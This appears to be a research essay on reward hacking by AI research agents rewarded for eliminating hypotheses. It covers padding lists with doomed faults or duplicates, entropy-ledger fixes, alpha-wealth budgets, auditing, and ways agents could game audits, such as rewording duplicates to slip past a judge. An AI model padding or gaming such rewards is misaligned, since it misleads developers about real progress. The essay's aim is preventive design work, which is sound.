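If the log records which component failed, each of the six equipment faults predicts a different entry. If their positions are far enough apart, the disc rule gives them 75% of the weight, and ruling them out earns the agent 2 bits under the KL rule, the same as with equal weights. If the log records only "fault" or "all clear", and the faults agree on every other test, they share a single position. Their combined weight then falls to a third, and the reward for ruling them out falls to 0.58 bits.

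The scorer can't tell that the controller hypothesis is bound to fail just by comparing it with the other hypotheses. The scorer also has to read the log.

### A ledger for additions

In the second family of repairs, the scorer tracks the list's entropy, deducting points from the agent for any increase and awarding them for any decrease, so it doesn't need to recognise padding. If the agent adds six equally weighted faults to A and B, the score changes as follows.

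| Step | Entropy afterwards | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with A and B | 1 bit | – | 0 |
| Add six faults | 3 bits | −2 | −2 |
| Read the log and rule out the faults | 1 bit | +2 | 0 |
| Decide between A and B | 0 bits | +1 | +1 |

The agent ends with 1 bit, exactly what it would have earned without adding the faults. To see that this always holds, let H₀ be the starting entropy and H₁, H₂ and so on the entropy after each step. The payments over T steps are

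(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_T₋₁ − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

Each intermediate entropy appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only the starting and final entropies remain. Adding 142 faults and then eliminating them no longer raises the score, whether the agent adds them together or one at a time. The weights the faults receive in between don't affect the score either, so the bias towards equal weights does no harm once the agent has eliminated the faults.

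Splitting A into 16 duplicates can now reduce the agent's score. The split deducts 2 bits. If the decisive test rules out A, the agent gets 3 bits back and finishes with 1. If the test rules out B, the 16 duplicates remain with 4 bits of entropy, and the agent finishes with −3. An agent that is 90% sure the test will rule out A expects 0.6 bits with the split and 1 bit without it. The agent therefore also has a reason to merge duplicates before it finishes.

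A developer who rewards the number of eliminations can keep the same kind of ledger by deducting one unit for each addition and awarding one for each elimination. Rewards under the KL rule can't cancel like this because they are never negative. The entropy ledger does allow negative rewards, so a developer who uses it has to accept that a surprising result from a good experiment will sometimes lower the agent's total.

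### What changes when later rewards count for less

The ledger is an example of potential-based reward shaping, the kind of bonus covered by Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 on the next turn is worth 0.9 now. Ng and colleagues assign each state a number called its potential, Φ, and define the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ as

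γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is negative entropy, the reward at each step is the old entropy minus γ times the new one. In the catalyst example, the agent loses 1.7 for adding the faults, then gains 2.1 for ruling them out and 1 for deciding between A and B. Discounted to the start, these are −1.70, 1.89 and 0.81, which add up to 1. In general, the discounted total is H₀ − γᵀH_T.

If a developer leaves out γ when calculating the charges and refunds, every addition slightly lowers the agent's total reward. The charge applies at full value but the later refund is discounted, so the total in the example falls to 0.61. The mistake also penalises an agent for adding carbon deposits as a hypothesis, even if it tests them on the next turn.

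Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policies are best. For tasks that end, this holds only if the final state has a potential of zero, so the scorer would have to credit the agent with any remaining entropy when the investigation closes. The total is then H₀ whatever the agent does, so the ledger gives it no incentive to pad the list or to run experiments. The incentive to experiment has to come from a separate reward for the right answer. The ledger can still show the agent during training which steps reduced the uncertainty, which was the main attraction of an elimination reward.

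If the scorer doesn't settle the remaining entropy, the agent earns more by finishing with a confident list, whether or not the favoured hypothesis is true. Suppose A and B start at 50% each, and the agent adds the hypothesis of an equipment fault. The scorer assigns the fault 90%, leaving 5% each for A and B. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.57, so the agent earns 0.43 bits for the addition and can keep them by never opening the log.

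### What the ledger doesn't charge for

The agent can still pad the starting list. Six faults added before the ledger opens raise H₀ from 1 bit to 3. The developer can have someone else set the starting list, or can open the ledger while the list is empty, so that the first draft also incurs a charge. With the second option, the agent can never finish above zero, and it can reach zero by listing one hypothesis and stopping. The reward for the right answer would again have to give the agent a reason to do more.

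The ledger also scores a serious late idea like padding. Suppose the agent adds carbon deposits to A and B, giving each of the three a third of the probability. It loses 0.58 bits for the addition, and if it then settles the question, it finishes with 1 bit, the same as if it had never proposed carbon. The laboratory test for carbon makes the addition a net loss. The agent does even worse if the budget runs out after an experiment that rules out A but can't distinguish B from carbon. The remaining entropy is then 1 bit and the agent's total is zero, so it would have scored higher without proposing carbon.

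A reward for the right answer can offset this. If carbon deposits have a 10% chance of being the true cause, listing and testing them raises the chance of a correct answer by up to 10 percentage points. An agent that expects to settle the question benefits from adding them if the reward for a correct answer is more than ten times the cost of the test.

The charge is also lower if new rivals take their weight from a catch-all. With 45% each on A and B and 10% on the catch-all, carbon deposits can take over the whole 10% without changing the entropy, so adding them incurs no charge. Splitting the 10% equally among six faults would lower the agent's score by 0.26 bits. However, a single fault that is bound to be ruled out could also take over the 10% without a charge, and the agent would gain 0.37 bits by ruling it out.

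### Budgets for testing

Statisticians already use a budget, called alpha-wealth, to limit the false discovery rate when they test many hypotheses in sequence. This rate is the average share of reported discoveries that are false. The researcher starts with a small budget and uses some of it on each test. A discovery adds to the budget, while a long run of tests without one makes the thresholds for later tests very strict.

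Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built such a budget into software for AI research agents. It uses a rule called LORD, which sets the threshold for test number t as

αₜ = γₜ · W₀ + (α − W₀) · Σ γₜ₋τ

Here α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the sum covers the times τ of earlier discoveries. The γ values here are a fixed series of fractions that add up to 1 and shrink over time, not discount factors. A test counts as a discovery if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the tested hypothesis were true, is no higher than αₜ.

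Sargsyan illustrates the rule with five proposed improvements to a wine classifier, using a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.5%. The first improvement has a p-value of 0.00009, which passes its threshold of 0.00027. This discovery raises the next threshold to 0.00247. The second improvement has a p-value of 0.048, so it fails, though it would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each one at 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41%, while Sargsyan's system kept it near 1%.

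Like other corrections for multiple testing, these budgets limit false positives but not easy eliminations. The agent even gains alpha-wealth when it correctly rejects "the valve is leaking". With Sargsyan's settings, an agent that first rejects six faults that were sure to fail faces a threshold of 0.0044 on its seventh test, 16 times the threshold on its first. The guarantee still holds, because one mistake is a smaller share of all rejections when six others are correct. But a chemist who cares only about the seventh result has less protection than the 5% target suggests.

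The guarantee also depends on how the tests are related. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *e-GAI* that rules like LORD need p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way, which is rare in practice. They propose rules that need weaker conditions and never add to the budget after a rejection. Under one of these, e-LORD, six straight rejections could make the next threshold almost seven times looser than the first or about nine times stricter, depending on a setting the user chooses. A strict setting would remove the benefit of rejecting doomed faults first, but the agent could still earn a separate elimination reward for rejecting them.

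Sargsyan's software is still a useful model for an entropy ledger. It provides no way to test a hypothesis without updating the budget, so an agent can't forget or skip the update. A developer could build the ledger the same way, so that adding a rival always incurs the charge.

### A penalty that stopped a proposer

Penalizing additions could also discourage an agent from proposing anything useful. The closest evidence comes from *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which trained one language model as both a proposer, which writes questions that require web searches, and a solver, which answers them. The proposer starts from a known answer, searches for related facts and writes a question. A filter checks the question's format and whether the model can answer it from the documents the proposer found. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails on a valid question,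 and normally gets zero for an invalid one.

In one run, Lu and colleagues changed the reward for an invalid question from 0 to −0.1. The share of valid questions fell towards zero. The proposer's output became more random, which made its questions even less likely to pass the filter. The solver's reward rose because the solver kept practising on a small stock of old questions, so a developer who watched only that reward would have thought training was going well.

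The training method probably made the penalty more harmful. It adjusted the model in proportion to the reward for a single question, so a reward of zero changed nothing, while a reward of −0.1 made that output less likely without making any particular alternative more likely. In a run with the ordinary reward, the share of valid questions rose from near zero to about 50%. If the penalised run started the same way, almost all of its early feedback was negative. Lu and colleagues report only one configuration with the penalty, so a different training method or a more capable proposer might have succeeded despite it.

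The penalty applied to invalid questions, whereas the entropy ledger charges for every added rival and refunds the charge if the agent later rules that rival out. But if a separate agent designs the experiments and collects the refunds, the proposer receives only the charges and would be in a similar position. Almost every rival it wrote, including carbon deposits, would lower its reward. A developer who divides the roles this way should at least credit the refunds to the proposer, and could delay the charge until most of the proposer's rivals are worth testing.

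## Auditing a list of rivals

An entropy ledger can penalize an agent as much for adding carbon deposits as for adding a stuck valve, because the formula ignores the content of the entries. A person or a separate model can audit the list by reading the entries, finding padding and missing rivals, and working out how much of the reward depended on them. No known tool does all of this for an agent that earns an elimination reward, but existing discovery systems and benchmarks contain most of the parts.

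The invented list in this example has 12 equally weighted entries. Four are versions of A: the particles grew together, the metal grains merged, the metal sintered (a chemist's word for the same process), and the metal lost surface because its particles joined. Two are versions of B that differ on whether sulphur in the feed peaked before or after hour 20. The other six are equipment faults.

The agent reads the log, which rules out the faults. The microscope shows no enlarged particles, which rules out every version of A. Stored gas samples then show that the sulphur peaked after hour 20, leaving one entry. The agent therefore earns the list's full starting entropy of log2(12), or 3.58 bits, under both the entropy and KL rules.

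| Check | What the auditor needs | Measure | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Each entry's date, author, source and prior, and the files the agent had opened | Share of entries with a complete record | The agent states misleading priors or reasons |
| Duplicates | The results each entry predicts for every available experiment | Number of entries left after merging | The predictions are missing or wrong |
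| Earlier refutation | The data on file when the agent added the entry | Share of entries those data had ruled out | The data are wrong, or the auditor uses later results |
| Relevance | The question the chemist wants answered | Number of entries left after merging trivial distinctions | The auditor misjudges what matters |
| Omissions | A null hypothesis and an independent list of serious rivals | Share of these on the agent's list | The independent list has the same gaps |
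| Rescoring | The findings of the other checks | Share of the reward that disappears | Mistakes in the other checks carry over |

### The history of each entry

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a system for keeping such records, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, and tests it on agents doing materials science. Each hypothesis has a file showing who added it, what observation it predicts, which earlier hypotheses it came from, and the agent's prior with a written reason. The agent can add events to the file but can't change or delete old ones. Each event includes a code calculated from the previous event, so if an old event were altered, it would no longer match the code in the next one.

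The agent can change its belief in a hypothesis only by attaching evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported if its probability is 0.8 or more, and refuted if it is 0.2 or less. It must give a reason for shelving a hypothesis it can't test further. It can refine or merge hypotheses only if it has already attached evidence to them or reached a verdict. That would stop an agent from refining A into 16 untested variants, though it could still enter them as new proposals.

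Without such a record, an auditor may have little to examine. Takahara and Mizoguchi also had an agent plan and run experiments without the protocol. Tests made up 83% of its steps in the research loop, and it never explicitly updated a belief.

Across three research tasks, every hypothesis to which the agent gave a prior above 0.7 ended up supported. According to Takahara and Mizoguchi, the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them. Merged hypotheses had an average prior of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones, so many of the high priors probably went to claims that rested on earlier tests, which favours the first explanation. But the agent certified its own evidence, so it is still unclear how severe its tests were. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or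 an independent auditor that works from the same records.

In a padded list, by contrast, the agent would call the rivals plausible when it added them, but the first easy check would rule them all out. The agent's stated priors won't reliably expose the padding, because honest priors would be near zero and reveal it, which gives the agent a reason to inflate them. The auditor therefore also needs a record of the files the agent opened. In the catalyst example, the record shows that the agent opened the reactor log on Monday and added the six faults on Tuesday with priors of 1/12 each.

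### Entries that predict the same results

AutoDiscovery looks for duplicate hypotheses by comparing their meanings. It first turns each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then builds a tree that joins the closest hypotheses first. At each join, the program gives GPT-4o a representative hypothesis from each group, broken down into context, variables and relationship, and prompts it several times to judge whether the two are equivalent. The groups are merged if more than 70% of the answers are yes. The original system removed duplicates only once, after the search had used up its budget.

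Agarwal and colleagues showed 120 pairs of hypotheses that the program had grouped together to people, who judged 91% of the pairs equivalent. Because every pair came from within a group, this check measures how often the program merged hypotheses wrongly, but not how many duplicates it missed. A developer could measure the misses by planting known rewordings in a list and counting how many the program fails to merge.

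When hypotheses have a fixed form, a program can find some duplicates exactly. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, asked language models for claims about two published tables of machine learning results. In one table, a claim that raising a setting has a higher effect under some condition means the same as a claim that lowering it has a lower effect there. Their original scoring method gave the two wordings opposite labels for at least 41 of 60 such claims. They later merged equivalent wordings before scoring, which reduced some sets of ten claims to six.

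Another benchmark, in *SEARCHING FOR WHAT MATTERS* (2026), treats two hypotheses as the same mechanism if they differ only in wording, direction or size of effect. This rule is sensible for counting discoveries, but it would merge "cleaner gas prolongs the catalyst's life" with "cleaner gas shortens it", which are rivals.

The auditor should compare the rivals' predictions. One way is to treat two entries as equally likely and calculate the expected information gain of the best available experiment for telling them apart. The gain is zero for A and its rewordings. If enlarged particles had a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.85 under a near-copy, a microscope image would have an expected gain of only 0.004 bits. A developer could merge every pair with a gain below a small threshold, such as 0.01 bits. This reduces the catalyst list from 12 entries to nine.

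### Rivals that the files had already ruled out

Next, the auditor gives each rival a probability using only the data on file when the agent added that rival, because every eliminated rival looks unlikely in hindsight. If the auditor used the microscope image, for example, A would look like padding too.

The threshold should be low. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol's refutation cut-off of 0.2 would flag carbon deposits even at a plant where they cause one failure in ten. With a threshold of 0.01, the auditor would keep carbon deposits and remove all six equipment faults, since the log had already ruled them out.

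The auditor can check the record of opened files to see whether the agent had read the log when it added the faults. The auditor should remove the reward either way, because the information was already on file, but the faults suggest a problem with the agent only if it had already read the log.

### Distinctions that do not matter

POPPER, the testing system that Fa and Culjak cite, checks that its tests are relevant. It breaks a broad hypothesis into narrower claims that data can test. Before running a test, it has a language model rate how strongly the narrower claim bears on the main hypothesis, and it discards tests with low ratings. Without this check, an agent could count a significant result on a side issue as support for the main hypothesis.

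This check alone wouldn't catch padding. A pressure test bears directly on the hypothesis that the valve leaks, so it would pass the check. The auditor also has to compare the entries with the chemist's question, which is whether to buy cleaner feed gas. Both versions of B are reasons to buy it, so the auditor merges them. If the chemist wanted to know which gas delivery was contaminated, the timing of the sulphur peak would matter, and the auditor should keep both versions.

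Banning hypotheses that look obvious would be easier, but Yang and Shi's preregistered study shows how this can exclude claims that are more likely to be true. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for proposing claims, keeping versions that scored well. In one run, a model scored the claims on novelty and quality, and the resulting instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". In one of the tables, claims of roughly these kinds were true 28% and 17% of the time, compared with 7% for other claims.

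The new instructions caused a 46% to 68% drop in the share of proposed claims that were true, while the judge's scores rose. In one comparison, the share of true claims fell from 87% to 28%, and the judge's average score rose from 8.25 to 8.88 out of 20.

Another set of instructions also told the model to drop anything "obvious from structure alone", but its score during development counted only true claims that other models had doubted. These instructions told the model to draft 30 claims and keep ten that it believed and expected other models to doubt. In tests with one model on one table, the share of true claims rose slightly, from 79% to 83%. Each set came from a single optimisation run, so the comparison only suggests that a ban on obvious claims is dangerous when the score doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. On the catalyst list, such a ban might remove sulphur poisoning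 because it is a textbook explanation.

### Serious rivals that are missing

Merging and removing entries can't show what the agent failed to list. A benchmark can measure these omissions with planted hypotheses. *SEARCHING FOR WHAT MATTERS* uses 15 artificial datasets containing 351 planted causes, along with decoys that may correlate with a real cause but don't directly affect the outcome. The tested systems received only the data and the name of the outcome. The evaluator tested each proposed cause by changing variables in the hidden model that generated the data, then calculated recall, the share of planted causes the system found.

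The best system, designed by the same researchers, had a recall of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for AutoDiscovery and 0.33 for a language model that couldn't run code. In 69% of its misses, the best system found a relevant variable but misdescribed the shape or size of the effect. An auditor therefore shouldn't count a serious rival as covered just because its name is on the list, since an experiment could eliminate a version with the wrong predictions even if the underlying cause were real.

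A language model proposed the planted causes, so the benchmark may leave out explanations that such models tend not to propose. A real investigation has no answer key, so the auditor needs an independent list of causes. In the catalyst example, that list comes from a handbook, which gives three common causes: particle growth, sulphur poisoning and carbon deposits. The agent listed the first two but missed carbon deposits.

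The auditor should also look for a null hypothesis. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 language models and agents propose hypotheses from the puzzles behind recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and counted claims of no effect, relationship or difference. Human authors rarely made such claims, and every model made them even less often. The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously.

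A developer can add the null hypothesis to every list. For the catalyst, the null is that the apparent loss of activity is measurement noise. If repeated measurements on file vary by 2% and activity fell by 40%, the auditor should record the null as already ruled out and give it no weight. Otherwise the agent could earn a reward for eliminating a rival that existing data had already ruled out.

### Rescoring the run

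The auditor can now recalculate the agent's reward for the same experiments using a corrected list. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above, and all entries have equal weight.

| List | Entries | Reward, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent wrote it | 12 | 3.58 |
| With the versions of A merged | 9 | 3.17 |
| With the equipment faults removed | 3 | 1.58 |
| With the versions of B merged | 2 | 1.00 |
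| With carbon deposits added | 3 | 0.58 |

Removing the padding from the list cuts the entropy reward by 72%. A reward for the number of eliminations would have fallen by 91%, from 11 to 1. Adding carbon deposits to the list lowers the entropy reward further because the experiments ruled out A but didn't distinguish sulphur poisoning from carbon. The feed always contains some sulphur, so the gas samples didn't show that sulphur had caused the damage. Two serious explanations therefore remain, although the agent finished with only one entry on its own list.

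The auditor should make all the corrections together, because under the entropy rule each group of padding seems less important while the others are still on the list. On the original list, merging only the versions of A removes 0.42 bits, deleting only the faults removes 1 bit, and merging only the versions of B removes 0.13 bits. These add up to 1.54 bits, but making all three corrections removes 2.58 bits.

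An auditor should use the other checks to identify suspect entries, rather than looking for the ones that earned the most reward. Yang and Shi removed the ten claims that had contributed most to their better instructions' advantage, which reduced that advantage from 1.77 to 0.07 on their main score. They point out that choosing claims this way biases the difference towards zero. The removal was a useful test of whether the result depended on a few claims, but it couldn't show that those claims were bad.

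Rescoring also keeps the experiments fixed, although with a clean list the agent might have skipped the gas samples and tested for carbon instead. The 72% figure therefore measures how much of the reward came from padding, not how much the padding harmed the investigation.

### How far to trust an automated auditor

Several of these checks require judgement, and models' judgements of scientific ideas often differ from those of experts. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate model-written hypotheses that addressed the same puzzles as the scientists' own recent papers, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Three models rated the hypotheses under the same instructions, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The models also gave most hypotheses similar scores, a little above the middle of the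 scale. These were older models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones may do better.

Training on the scientists' ratings helped. In biology, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way identified which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more probable 67% of the time, while the strongest general-purpose models in the comparison managed about 55%. But Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated hypotheses as more probable when they resembled the scientists' own, so an auditor trained on these ratings might learn to reject unfamiliar rivals.

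Automated judges seem better at comparing models over many cases. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write hypotheses for 988 cases, including server failures and accident investigations. A model judge compared two answers at a time, partly on how broad and distinct the hypotheses were. In a check with 1,500 comparisons, its ranking closely matched the experts', with a Kendall correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was only 0.53 in biomedical science. When the judge instead scored answers from 1 to 5, at least 95% of the scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher.

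These results are compatible because a ranking combines many comparisons and can be accurate even if many individual judgements are wrong. A developer could reasonably use an automated judge to compare two agents over hundreds of lists, but should be wary of letting it remove a particular rival from a list. Neither study tested narrower questions, such as whether a log rules out a stuck valve. Models may answer those more reliably because the questions have definite answers. A chemist should still decide which distinctions matter and which rivals are serious.

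### When the audit affects the reward

If a developer adds an audit measure to the reward, the agent has a reason to satisfy the measure instead of writing a better list. A penalty for duplicates encourages the agent to reword a rival until the judge calls the two versions equivalent only 65% of the time, just below AutoDiscovery's threshold. A penalty for rivals the agent had already seen refuted encourages it to write the list before opening any files. A bonus for matching the handbook encourages copying it, whether or not its explanations fit the case. These examples are inferred, but Yang and Shi's judge-guided instructions are an observed case of a search raising a judge's score while the claims became less accurate.

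The measure itself may also be faulty. Yang and Shi originally asked a panel of models only for the probability that an effect was higher under a given condition. They counted the remainder as the probability that the effect was lower, even though the remainder included the possibility of no difference. If the panel would have given 30% to higher, 10% to lower and 60% to no difference, a claim that the effect was lower received a prior of 70% instead of 10%. As a result, no true claim that an effect was lower could count as surprising, although more than half of the true claims were of that kind. The measure passed three preregistered stages before an outside audit pointed to the problem.

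A developer can reduce the cost of auditing by checking lists at random. Let g be the extra reward from padding, p the probability of an audit and d the probability that the audit detects padding. If a detected agent loses the extra reward and a fine F, padding is unprofitable when

F > g · (1/(p · d) − 1)

In the catalyst example, padding added 2.58 bits of reward. If the developer audits one list in ten and detects padding 80% of the time, deterring it requires taking back the extra reward and adding a fine of more than 29.7 bits. If the developer audits half the lists, the fine has to exceed 3.9 bits. Taking back the extra reward without a fine can't deter padding unless the audits catch every case.

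Large fines make the auditor's mistakes more harmful. If the developer audits one list in ten and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest lists, a fine of 29.7 bits reduces an honest agent's reward by about 0.15 bits per list on average. That is small compared with the 1 bit from a decisive test, but the loss comes as a rare and severe penalty, which could discourage the agent from proposing unusual rivals. Even with random audits, training still reinforces any padding that escapes detection. If the auditor catches most doomed rivals but few duplicates, training will favour duplicates. Varying the checks and the judge would make it harder for the agent to adapt to any one weakness.

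A developer can keep audit results out of the reward by waiting until after training to audit a sample of the agent's lists. The developer then uses the results to decide whether to release the model or change the scoring rule. The agent gets no audit feedback on individual lists, and the auditor can use a newer judge that the agent couldn't have tested its wording on. But the agent is still rewarded for padding during training, so the developer may have to discard an expensive training run. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is also still selecting for lists that satisfy the audit, but with one result per training run instead of one per list.
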